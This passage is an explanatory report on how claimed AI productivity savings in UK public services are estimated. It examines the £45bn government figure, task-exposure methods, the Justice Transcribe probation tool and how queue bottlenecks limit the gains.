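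Time savings may also get harder to estimate as the tools improve. An official who has written emails for 20 years has some idea how long one takes, but much less idea how long it would have taken her to build software she could never have built alone. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The gain in speed is huge because the dashboard would have taken so long to make without AI, but the gain in value may be modest because the researchers might never otherwise have bothered to make it. METR therefore asked people how much more value they were creating, which is a better question, although the answers are still self-reported.

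Better models also won't fix the measurement problems caused by volunteers, unanswered surveys and scales that stop at zero. These problems can exaggerate the savings from a good tool as easily as those from a bad one. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has instead timed people doing set tasks with and without AI, and graded the results so that a fast but poor answer does not count as a saving.

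## How are small time savings turned into claims of billions?

Analysts arrive at billions of pounds by multiplying a few minutes saved a day across a large workforce. Suppose a government employs a million office staff at £50,000 a year each, including pension contributions and national insurance. Users in the Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. If all million staff saved that much, the time would be worth £2.9bn a year, but the government would still spend the same £50bn employing them.

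Most of Britain's best-known figure, £45bn a year, depends on a judgement about which tasks computers could take over. The government published the figure in January 2025, before it had reported the Copilot results.

### Where the £45 billion came from

The UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could bring "over £45 billion per year of unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4–7% of public spending. The total therefore combined cashable savings with non-cashable benefits from the start. The consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*.

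The estimate also covers much more than AI. A written answer from the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), divides it into £36bn from automating routine tasks, £4bn from moving services online and £6bn from reducing fraud. (These add up to £46bn, presumably because of rounding.) Even the £36bn includes simplifying processes, which can save time without AI, for example when an office scraps an unnecessary form. Richard Pope, a former civil servant who helped build GOV.UK, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that new planning software had saved council officers "loads of time", and that he didn't think there was any AI in it. He worried that ministers had come to treat AI and savings as the same thing.

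The review did not show how it reached its total of £45bn. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2025 that the relevant paragraph cited only evidence that public sector productivity had fallen. He agreed that it had fallen but said this was no basis for the figure.

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, gave more detail in a letter to the committee in April 2025. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target through tech?* reports that the Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology team, analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and that officials then applied the results to the whole public sector. The Lords answer describes the starting point more narrowly, as an analysis of the civil service. Either way, the estimate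 includes people whose work the analysts had not studied, and AI's usefulness to a caseworker is a poor guide to its usefulness to a teaching assistant or a firefighter.

Clark's letter called the £36bn a conservative estimate and put the upper end at £72bn, which would raise the overall total from £45bn to £82bn. These totals probably explain the review's percentages, since if £45bn is 4% of public spending, 7% is about £79bn. The letter gave no date for the gains and said officials still had to work out what the projects would cost.

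At the October hearing, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, raised the most contentious assumption. She said the technology department had told the committee that the method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated. Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) quotes the department as also assuming that 10% of non-routine tasks could be automated, though the transcript doesn't mention these. Asked whether he agreed with the 100% figure, Davies replied, "I do not know what a routine task is," and said he doubted that the government knew either.

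The definition determines most of the result. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports figures that the news site POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests. The government classed 62% of administrative assistants' work as routine, 48% of executive officers' and none of senior civil servants'. Under the rule that AI can do 100% of routine tasks and 10% of others, it could take over about 66% of an administrative assistant's time. If it could do only half of the routine tasks and none of the others, the figure would be 31%. An estimate that assumes computers can do every routine task does not seem conservative.

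### From a task list to a total

Many estimates of AI's effect on work use a similar method. Analysts start with a database that breaks each occupation into tasks, and estimate how much time people spend on each one. They then rate each task's *exposure*, the extent to which AI could do it or speed it up. Multiplying the time by the rating gives the hours AI could save in each job, and multiplying those hours by headcount and wages gives their value in money.

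In the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker might spend eight hours of a 37-hour week summarising medical letters, six hours writing to claimants and the rest on interviews and decisions. Before anyone has timed these tasks or used an AI tool, the analyst might estimate that AI could halve the time spent summarising and cut the time spent writing to claimants by a third. That would save six hours a week, or 16% of the caseworker's time. At £50,000 a year, the saving is worth about £8,100 per caseworker, or £8.1m for an office of 1,000.

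Exposure ratings are the weakest part of these estimates because the same jobs can look very different depending on how much help from AI counts as exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) found that nearly all UK jobs had some exposure by 2023/24 but only a minority were heavily affected. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector workers' tasks. "Partly" matters because a task that AI can shorten by a tenth offers a much smaller gain than one it can almost finish.

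Whether an estimate counts "routine" or "exposed" work also affects whose time is included in the total. *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that recent American studies consistently find higher-paid work more exposed to AI. The British figures place the potential mainly in junior grades. Both could be right, because writing a minister's speech isn't routine, but a language model can draft one. An estimate based on exposure would probably include more hours worked by expensive staff.

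Analysts increasingly ask a language model to do the rating because it can get through thousands of task descriptions quickly. According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls this circular because the AI is judging its own abilities. Task descriptions also leave out details that any rater, human or AI, would need. For example, "assess medical evidence" does not mention that half the letters arrive as poor scans, or that a doctor has to sign off the result.

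These ratings may still be useful. GovAI points out that US industries with higher average wages also use more AI, which fits the exposure studies. This suggests the ratings can help predict where people will use AI, but it is little help in estimating how many hours they will save. GovAI concludes that nobody yet knows how accurate estimates from task descriptions are. The usual alternative is to give AI to a randomly chosen group of workers and compare their productivity with that of the others.

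Small differences in the assumptions also multiply into large differences in the estimated savings. The next table shows this with invented percentages for the government with a million staff and a £50bn wage bill.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time spent on tasks AI can help with | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of that time AI saves | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of staff who use it | 60% | 80% | 100% |
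| Share of all working time saved | 5.4% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Value of the time per year | £2.7bn | £6.4bn | £12.5bn |

The highest total is 4.6 times the lowest, even though each low assumption is only a quarter below the middle one and each high assumption only a quarter above it. Few people could say with confidence whether 30% or 40% was closer to the truth.

### What the totals usually leave out

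The middle estimate of £6.4bn is the value of the time saved before subtracting the cost of the AI and the time spent checking its work. If checking and correcting took up a quarter of the time saved, the estimate would fall to £4.8bn.

*An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) cites an official estimate that 28% of government systems depend on unacceptably outdated technology. If staff could not use the AI tool for 28% of their work as a result, the £4.8bn would fall to about £3.5bn. The smallest of the three deductions is for licences. A million Copilot licences at the list price of £277 each would take off another £0.3bn, leaving £3.2bn, half the original estimate.

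This still leaves out the costs of replacing the outdated systems, training staff, and running old and new processes side by side during the changeover. Replacing the systems may be the largest cost, and it is risky. Hoskins reports that only 9% of the government's major IT upgrade projects had a high likelihood of success. The government may also lack the skills. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown noted in his House of Commons letter of March 2026 that 5.5% of civil servants had digital expertise in April 2025, against a government target of 10%.

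Errors are harder to price because another organisation may have to deal with them. Hoskins gives the example of a police force that uses AI to write up witness statements. Officers save time, but if the statements miss important details, prosecutors have to verify them and courts have to hear challenges to them. A calculation based on officers' tasks would count the time saved but leave out the extra work for prosecutors and courts.

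Some estimators try to subtract costs. The Tony Blair Institute estimated how quickly the public sector could adopt AI and what that would cost, then reported a net saving. This is better than stopping at the gross figure, although the net saving still depends on the original task ratings. The £45bn figure has no such deduction, and the review's phrase "full potential digitisation" suggests that it is based on complete take-up.

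### From potential to forecast

According to the review, the £45bn "could be achieved". That same week, the UK government said in a press release that public services "are missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings", enough to pay for every primary school in the country for a year. The comparison makes the whole sum sound like cash, but some of it is non-cashable benefits.

By March, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was saying that digital reform could make "massive savings, £45 billion savings in efficiency", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The phrase no longer included the productivity benefits. This could happen without anyone trying to mislead, because the qualifications to the £45 billion figure don't fit in a headline.

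Ministers were more careful when members of both Houses asked what the £45bn meant for the public finances. According to the Lords answer in April 2025, a "sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, but it gave no percentage. When asked whether the £45bn had gone into the official economic forecasts, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied in *Electronic Government: Reviews* (2025) that it represented "long-term potential benefits". In July Darren Jones, also at the Treasury, gave a similar explanation when an MP asked why the figure was missing from the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

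By May 2026 the £45bn figure had changed from a minimum to a maximum, apparently without anyone publishing a new calculation. In the original review the figure was "over" £45bn, and Clark had presented the £36bn from simplification and automation as the low end of a range. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department, now said the gains were "up to" £45bn a year, including "up to" £36bn from that category. She described the figure as "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving".

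The £45bn did not become a budget line. Davies told MPs that the efficiency plans published with the Spending Review totalled about £8bn or £9bn, which he thought much more reasonable. About three-quarters of the plans mentioned AI, but they gave little detail about which projects would produce the savings. An estimate of potential savings can become a budget assumption when ministers use it to justify spending on AI and departments then count on some unspecified part of the gain to meet their savings targets.

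Davies also thought that cutting spending by £45bn would be very difficult without large cuts in staff or infrastructure, where most of the money goes. He considered improving services by the same value within existing budgets "more achievable", though he could not say how much more without knowing where the figure came from. He expected bigger short-term gains from working wi-fi and laptops that don't take half an hour to start.

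### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

In *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*, a briefing published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in May 2026, Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies examine the whole body of research behind such numbers. Their main concern is how much can depend on one weak study. They warn, in a passage quoted by Markson, that "a single productivity estimate or methodology can contribute to decisions to spend billions" and can fix a government's choice of technology for years.

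According to the briefing, researchers mostly measure time and cost, and seldom check whether services get better or fairer. They rarely account for the lifetime cost of the technology, or for what else the government could have bought with the money. Few return after a pilot to see whether the gains lasted. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, adds in Global Government Forum that studies based on task databases often have no input from the people who do the jobs.

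Parker is also concerned about industry influence. AI companies fund studies, supply the tools that researchers test and publish their own reports. Parker writes that they are too often "mark(et)ing their own homework". For example, the government's announcements have repeated an estimate, from a report commissioned by Google, that AI could be worth £400bn to the whole British economy. Google sells AI and benefits if governments believe the figure, though that does not make it wrong.

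The briefing warns that single studies have become more influential because of tools "designed to automate and scale the current approaches to productivity estimates" inside the civil service. A department could use such a tool to produce an estimate for every job it has, without commissioning any research. If the underlying method overrates what AI can do with a medical letter, every estimate involving medical letters will be too high. Similar results from ten departments would look like independent evidence, even though they all contained the same error.

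The institute recommends that researchers publish ranges, test task ratings in real workplaces and ask workers to review them. Testing seems the most valuable of these, because a range is not much help if it leaves out the most doubtful assumption. The government already had a range for automation, £36bn to £72bn, but even the lowest figure assumed complete automation of routine tasks.

The institute's critique offers no alternative estimate, so it cannot show how far off the £45bn figure is. Parker also says the institute did not aim to single out particular studies. The institute is not opposed to the technology, and its research with social workers suggested that transcription tools could make their work more efficient and improve the care they give.

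### What such estimates are good for

Those who produced these figures can reasonably say they never meant them as budgets. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said in a second written answer, in May 2025 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), that the £45bn figure was meant "to highlight the value at stake". Any project would still need its own cost-benefit appraisal under the Green Book.

Laura Gilbert, who set up the government's AI incubator and had seen some of the methods, told MPs in March 2025 that they were "perfectly good" for a rough estimate, "but of course it is a guess". She also said several organisations had reached similar figures. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds if they all used similar task ratings.

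The estimate is fairly reliable for ranking broad opportunities. It is £36bn for automation and £6bn for fraud reduction, so if the fraud figure is correct, the automation figure would have to be overstated sixfold for the two to be equal. The 4.6-fold spread in the table above would not change their order.

But a minister deciding where to start needs to compare particular services, and the government declined to break the figure down by department. Baroness Jones said it was not designed to guide individual organisations in that way. The figure can therefore support the case for spending on automation in general, but it can't help a minister decide whether to start with the benefits office or the passport office.

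Instead of the £45bn figure, Gilbert wanted a list of 15 to 25 specific things for the government to do, with an evaluation of what each would bring. She did not think anyone could ever announce that the £45bn had been achieved. She expected some large, easy gains at first, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could have been doing something more useful.

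## What do staff do with the time that AI frees?

Most people who save time with AI say they spend it on other work. Finding out which work, or whether the public benefits, is much harder. A benefits caseworker who finishes a file early might decide another claim, ring a claimant or go home on time, but only deciding another claim raises the office's output.

### Seven uses for a freed hour

| Use | What it produces | Can a manager direct it? | Where it would show |
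|---|---|---|---|
| More cases | Higher output, if cases are waiting | Yes | Case system |
| Better work on the same cases | Fewer errors, perhaps better outcomes | Partly | Audits and appeals, much later |
| Postponed work | A smaller backlog | Yes | Backlog figures, if anyone keeps them |
| New tasks | Depends on the task | Yes, if the manager knows about them | Rarely anywhere |
| Checking AI output | Fewer AI mistakes in the files | Yes | Edit logs, if the tool keeps them |
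| Less unpaid overtime | Shorter days for staff | Hardly | Nowhere |
| Rest | Less tired staff | No | Nowhere |

Managers find it hard to direct freed time toward better work because a case system records careful and hasty decisions in the same way. A manager can ask for longer interviews but may not learn for a year whether fewer claimants appealed. Progress on postponed work is easier to see, but the gain ends once staff have cleared the backlog.

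Staff can use the time AI frees to work less unpaid overtime. Suppose a caseworker stays until seven every evening to finish her notes, and an AI tool lets her leave at six. She saves an hour a day, but the office still decides the same number of claims on the same budget, and her timesheet still shows 7.4 hours. Her employer gains only if she is now less likely to fall ill or resign.

### What Danish workers did with it

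The best evidence on how workers use the time AI frees comes from Denmark and covers both private firms and public bodies. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations about their use of AI chatbots in late 2023 and again in late 2024, then linked the answers to official records of their jobs, hours and pay. Each round drew about 25,000 complete responses. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

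Users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working hours, or 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is less than in most of the government trials, partly because Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for how often people used the tools.

People who saved any time also said what they did with it, and could give more than one answer:

| Occupation | Share in public sector | Working time saved | Other tasks | More time on the same tasks | Breaks | Leisure |
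|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 79% | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Legal professionals | 56% | 2.6% | 85% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| Office clerks | 49% | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Software developers | under 1% | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% | 8% |
| All 11 occupations | 28% | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 7% | 6% |

The last four columns give shares of people, not of time. A clerk who spent 50 minutes on other tasks and five on a coffee break counts once under each. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell the national statistics office that they spent the time on leisure.

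Some of the other work exists only because of AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with roughly 17% where employers encouraged their use, supplied them or trained people to use them. About a third of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter was fitting the tools into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had not used a chatbot also reported new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

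Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether the time savings changed hours or pay by comparing chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, users' hours and pay had not measurably changed relative to non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut their total hours relative to other workplaces either. Even people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use saw no change in earnings.

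If users had, on average, cut their recorded hours by the full 3%, these figures would have shown it, so that did not happen widely. The result is weaker for clerks and teachers because their reported savings were small and the estimates for single occupations are less precise. The records also probably miss unpaid overtime, so the recorded hours of a teacher who no longer marks work at ten at night would not change.

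Humlum and Vestergaard think employers absorbed the time savings by reorganising tasks. People who reported larger savings were more likely to report new tasks, which fits this explanation. They accept that some workers may have overestimated the time they saved. The records contain hours and pay but no measure of what the workers produced, so they don't show whether the other tasks were worth doing. Chatbots have also become far more capable since 2024, and an employer might find it harder to absorb a saving of 15% than one of 3%.

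### Why ten small savings don't free a post

Suppose ten people in the benefits office each save 26 minutes a day, the figure from the British Copilot trial. Together they free 4.3 hours a day, or 0.59 of a full-time post at 7.4 hours a day. If one of them leaves and is not replaced, the other nine are about 3.1 hours a day short, so each has to save another 20 minutes. The office would need about 17 people for 26 minutes each to add up to one full working day.

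Even 17 people are enough only if they can do each other's work. The ten in the example have different skills. One handles appeals, another reads medical letters, and a third runs the payroll. If the appeals officer resigns, colleagues would have to cover the work without knowing the law on appeals, using freed time that comes a few minutes at a time.

Some kinds of work turn saved minutes into extra output without a manager having to act. When a team shares a single queue of claims, for example, a caseworker who finishes early takes the next one, and the team decides more claims unless they then wait at a later step. When the queue shrinks, the manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled, since any team member can cover for any other.

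Where people hold separate jobs, somebody has to redesign the work. A manager would first need to know which tasks had become shorter and by how much, preferably from logs or timings rather than a survey. The manager would then give what is left of a task to fewer people. If ten people each spend an hour a day on medical letters, and AI halves that, two people could do nearly all of it while the other eight gained a usable block of time. The two would need training, access to everyone's files and perhaps a different grade. The office would still have to wait for a vacancy in the right place or pay for a redundancy. Whoever would have to run this reorganisation may not think a 26-minute saving is worth the usual costs and arguments.

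### Justice Transcribe

Time saved in probation is especially hard to pool because each officer has a personal caseload. The Probation Service in England and Wales supervised 241,540 people in March 2025, all either serving sentences in the community or released from prison, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). Officers meet these people regularly and write up each meeting. Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice developed in-house, transcribes the conversation and summarises it for the case record.

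The Ministry of Justice piloted the tool in 2025 and rolled it out to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Use grew quickly. The first release of the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counted over 150,000 summarised meetings between October 2025 and 12 February 2026. The ministry had counted over 800,000 by 2 June, and its *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports over 1.5 million by 14 September, with more than 12,000 officers using the tool.

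These are counts of meetings, and the Ministry of Justice converts them into hours by assuming that each summary saves about ten minutes. The assumption comes from the team in charge of changing how the probation workforce operates. On that basis, 150,000 meetings give 25,000 hours, and the 1.2 million meetings counted by the end of July give 200,000. The ministry calls these totals illustrative and warns that they do not account for how long meetings were, how officers used the tool or how good the summaries were. Even when an officer discards a summary and writes a new one, the total presumably still counts ten minutes saved.

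David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, was less careful and described the trials as "saving 25,000 hours of time", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*.

Ten minutes is a plausible saving. The Ministry of Justice reported that its pilot cut note-taking time by 75%. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, cites a later figure of 50%. Saving ten minutes would be a 75% cut if a note used to take about 13 minutes, or a 50% cut if it took 20. But the ministry does not say whether the ten minutes allow for time spent reading and correcting the summary.

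The June data release also included a forecast that Justice Transcribe would save staff who manage sentences around 450,000 hours a year. The ministry based it on assumptions about how many officers would use the tool, how many meetings they would hold and how much time each summary would save, and described it as "not a measure of observed time saved". In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented Justice Transcribe as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News reports that the case study estimates the tool "could" save 450,000 hours a year. Since the two figures are the same, the auditors presumably used the ministry's forecast instead of making their own.

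Saving 450,000 hours a year at ten minutes per meeting would take 2.7 million meetings. Officers summarised about 700,000 meetings between 2 June and 14 September, a pace of roughly 2.5 million a year, so the forecast number of meetings looks reasonable. The ten-minute saving is doubtful. If the real saving is five minutes, the same meetings would free half as much time.

### 276 posts across 12,000 desks

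If a full-time employee works 1,628 hours a year, as in the benefits office, 450,000 hours equal the work of about 276 full-time staff. Russell Webster's *Probation “weak” and short of 3,150 staff* (2025) summarises the National Audit Office's findings. If the forecast is entirely right, the tool makes up about 9% of that 3,150-person shortage.

The 276 posts are also a way of expressing the total time saved. That time is spread across 12,000 officers, who each gain about 37 hours a year, which is ten minutes a working day or a little over 2% of their time. An officer with 40 people on her caseload (an invented number) could take on one more. If all officers instead gave the time to the people they already supervise, each person would get just under two extra hours a year, or about two minutes a week.

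The service wants a much larger reduction than that. It has set up a programme to cut workloads by 25%, partly by changing how much supervision people receive, according to Civil Service World's *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme*. On this measure, Justice Transcribe would deliver less than a tenth of the planned cut, which is still a lot for a single note-taking tool.

### Did the time go to supervision?

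The Ministry of Justice writes in its explorer that the tool lets officers "spend more time on meaningful engagement and rehabilitative work". There is little published evidence for this. According to Scottish Legal News, staff said they spent less time on notes, produced better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise.

More effective engagement would be valuable, but it may be unrelated to freed time. An officer who no longer has to type during a meeting can look at the person and listen. That improves the meeting, and she can still use the ten minutes she saves afterwards for something else.

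The most specific account of how staff used the saved time comes from an officer in the pilot quoted by the ministry. The officer had ten appointments in one day and, for the first time, finished every note before going home: "I walked out at 8pm with everything logged." The next morning was free for other tasks instead of catching up. The saved time went into work that the officer would otherwise have postponed, and the day was still far too long. Overloaded staff may well clear overdue work first and only then add supervision, but a single officer's story is not enough to establish this.

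McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that less note-taking may lead to better relationships, but they warn against assuming so, because taking notes by hand may also be part of how an officer engages with someone. They add that staff who have to check AI output carefully can end up with more administration than before. The work can also fall to other people, as in a Hertfordshire police trial of AI-written witness statements, where disclosure officers and prosecutors had to disclose every version the tool produced.

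Official statistics could help to show what probation officers do with the time that AI frees. The Ministry of Justice's *Appointments Offered to People on Probation* (2026) compares the number of face-to-face appointments that officers offered with the number expected under the service's own policy. It covers 2023 to 2025, stopping just before the national roll-out. An update for 2026 would show whether officers began to offer more appointments. But the service is changing its supervision rules at the same time, so it would be hard to attribute a rise or fall to the tool.

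### What is known about accuracy

Probation officers rely on case notes to judge whether someone is dangerous, so a summary that leaves out a threat against a former partner could do serious harm. The ministry has mainly published data on user satisfaction. By June 2026, users had left more than 63,000 reviews in the app, with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of five. The ministry cautions that these ratings are voluntary and do not represent all users. They also cannot account for omissions that officers did not notice.

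None of the ministry's data releases from February, June and August gives an error rate. The UK government has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts, which suggests that this isn't yet known, at least for courts. Probation officers don't need every word, as courts do, so the tool could fail that test and still be good enough for supervision notes. It could also pass and still produce poor notes, because a summary can omit or distort what the transcript records correctly. Public bodies use a standard government format to describe how their algorithms work, and the ministry's explorer lists the entry for Justice Transcribe as still in progress.

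### Reallocation as a success

A tool that frees time without lowering the budget can be what an understaffed service needs. In March 2025 the Probation Service had 5,636 full-time equivalent staff in the Probation Officer grade, 79% of its target. Civil Service World reports that practitioners adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases in 2024, down from 60% in 2018–19. Using the saved time to cut posts would make little sense while the service is this short of staff and assesses risk this poorly.

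Demand is also rising. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect the Sentencing Act 2026, which increases the use of community sentences, to put more pressure on the service, and the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026) lists demand exceeding capacity in probation among the ministry's main risks. Recruitment is slow to help, because staff inexperience is part of the reason for the poor performance, whereas Justice Transcribe frees time for staff who already know the work. If the tool only keeps caseloads from getting worse, that is still a benefit, but a before-and-after comparison would not show it.

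At the £25 an hour used for the benefits office, 450,000 hours are worth only about £11m a year, or 0.8% of the £1.45bn that the service cost to run in 2023–24. Any department can say that its staff have moved their saved time to the front line, but nobody can check this without a record of what they did. The claim would be more convincing if managers had decided beforehand what the time was for, such as a fuller risk assessment for every new case, and then counted how often it happened.

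The probation unions' published demands are about workload in general, not AI. Napo, which represents probation staff, says the service now accepts that it has a workload crisis. The unions want substantial new funding, an immediate end to post-sentence supervision (extra supervision that follows some short prison sentences) and an agreed limit on the number of cases held at once. Such a limit would restrict how far managers could use the time AI saves to increase caseloads, so more of that time would go to existing cases, overdue work or shorter days.

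The unions also say that the service's official workload measure leaves out some of the work staff do. If they are right, some of the time that AI frees was never counted, so the recorded workload will not fall when officers get that time back.

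## When does faster work by staff fail to shorten waiting times?

Suppose one team in the benefits office has 10,000 claims waiting and decides 500 a week. A person who applies today will wait about 20 weeks for the team to get through the claims ahead of hers. If 500 new claims arrive each week, the queue and the wait stay the same length. For the wait to keep falling, the team has to decide more claims than it receives, and it may not manage this even if staff spend all the time AI saves them on deciding claims.

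### A faster step in a slow case

Say an officer spends five hours on a typical claim, including one hour reading medical letters. An AI tool that triples her reading speed cuts that hour to 20 minutes. The claim now takes four hours and 20 minutes, 13% less than before, so she can decide 15% more claims a week. The team could go from 500 decisions a week to about 575.

If a step takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, each case takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the time it took before. Here that is 1 − 0.2 + 0.2/3, or 0.87. Even if AI read the letters instantly, the officer could decide only 25% more claims, because the other four hours would remain. A tool that tripled her speed on work that takes three of the five hours would cut each claim to three hours, and she could decide 67% more.

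### How a queue moves to the next step

The 575 decisions are only potential output. Suppose every claim needs a medical assessment after the officer has prepared the file, and the assessors can see 500 people a week. The officers now send them 575 files a week. After a year the officers' queue has shrunk from 10,000 to 6,100, but 3,900 people are now waiting for an assessor. The office still finishes 500 claims a week, 10,000 people are still waiting, and a new claimant still waits 20 weeks. A fully booked hearing room has the same effect, and so does a legal requirement that one particular official sign each decision.

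Something close to this happened in the UK asylum system. The Home Office decides asylum claims, and people it refuses can usually appeal to a tribunal. The Home Office made about 108,000 initial decisions in 2025, 63% more than the year before, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026), a briefing from a research group at Oxford. Refusals rose quickly too. The tribunal received around 63,000 new asylum appeals that year and decided 26,000, so its asylum backlog almost doubled to a record 80,000.

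AI may have played no part in this. The Migration Observatory names caseworker productivity as a key driver, and faster work affects a queue in the same way whether or not AI is the reason for it. Faster decisions were also only part of the cause of the backlog. More than half of the rise in immigration and asylum appeals since 2021 came from people making more claims, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* The number of cases the tribunal closed per sitting day had stayed roughly flat since 2018–19.

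Most people who applied for asylum in the first half of 2025 had an initial decision within six months. Those the Home Office accepted gained, because they could stop waiting, but those it refused joined a slower queue for appeals. The asylum appeals that the tribunal closed in April to June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). People appealing now may wait longer, because the average covers only finished cases. The tribunal had 87,450 asylum appeals open in March 2026, according to *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*, and it closed roughly 8,800 in the following quarter. At that pace, clearing the open appeals would take about two and a half years.

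The same thing can happen outside government. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Those who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions of software.

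Somebody still had to review the code and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, from the way the gains shrank at each stage. At zero, extra code would add nothing without extra review, so 0.25 means that people were still hard to replace. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but people's total use of them did not.

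The study was not randomised, and it leaves out software that organisations write for their own use, as governments often do. Each release may also contain more than it used to. Better tools did increase releases by more than autocomplete alone, which had raised them by only about 10%. But even in software development, where AI is most advanced, most of the extra work never became a finished product.

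### When more people apply

The benefits office also cannot control how many people apply. The next table uses the team with 10,000 waiting claims and assumes that nothing delays its 575 decisions.

| New claims a week | Decisions a week | Queue after one year | Wait after one year | Wait after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 500 | 575 | 6,100 | 11 weeks | 4 weeks |
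| 550 | 575 | 8,700 | 15 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 600 | 575 | 11,300 | 20 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 600 | 500 | 15,200 | 30 weeks | 41 weeks |

If claims rise by 10%, to 550 a week, the wait still falls, but much more slowly. If they rise by 20%, to 600, the wait after a year is back to about 20 weeks and still growing. Without the tool, it would have reached 30 weeks, but anyone who only compared waiting times before and after would conclude that the tool had achieved nothing.

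Claims might rise because AI makes it easier to apply. The effort of dealing with government used to hold demand down, as PA Consulting points out in *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?*. Now a person can produce a claim, a complaint or an objection to a neighbour's extension in a few minutes. Shorter delays can also bring in more cases. The IFS notes that long delays may discourage people from pursuing an appeal, so some of those people will presumably appeal if the delays shrink.

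Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, is an example. Until 2023 it dealt with about 30,000 matters in a typical year, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports that it received 44,075 in 2024–25 and almost as many in the first ten months of 2025–26. The projection for the full year was up to 55,000.

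The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, thinks AI is the main cause and called this "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn" (iTnews, *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*). He later said that about 40% of applicants admit to using AI and that the real share is probably a bit higher (QLS Proctor, *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI, funding cuts hit*, 2026).

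I think Hatcher is probably right that AI matters a great deal, but the 40% figure doesn't prove that it is the main cause. If that figure held for all 55,000 matters, 22,000 applicants would have used AI, while the annual total has risen by 25,000. AI-written applications could explain most of that rise only if most of these applicants would not have applied without AI, and some surely would have. But other people may have written their own applications after a chatbot told them they had a case. The commission's general manager mentions other changes, including tight budgets, more people representing themselves and a ten-year shift from collective disputes to individual ones.

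Whatever the cause, the commission fell behind. In January 2026 its members had 45% more matters on hand than a year earlier, and its staff had 55% more. Staff processed 57% of applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. These figures come from an email from the general manager, which Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released.

AI-written applications may also take longer to handle. Hatcher described applicants who give the AI a few basic facts, from which it "invents the whole story" in a plausible form. Suppose, for illustration, that officers at the benefits office took 20% longer on 40% of claims for this reason. The average time per claim would rise by 8%, and the 15% gain in output would shrink to about 7%.

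AI does not cause every surge in complaints. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales recorded its sharpest ever rise in complaints in the year to March 2026, which it attributed to pressure on public services. It also closed 29% more complaints than the year before, a record.

### Information requests in the United States

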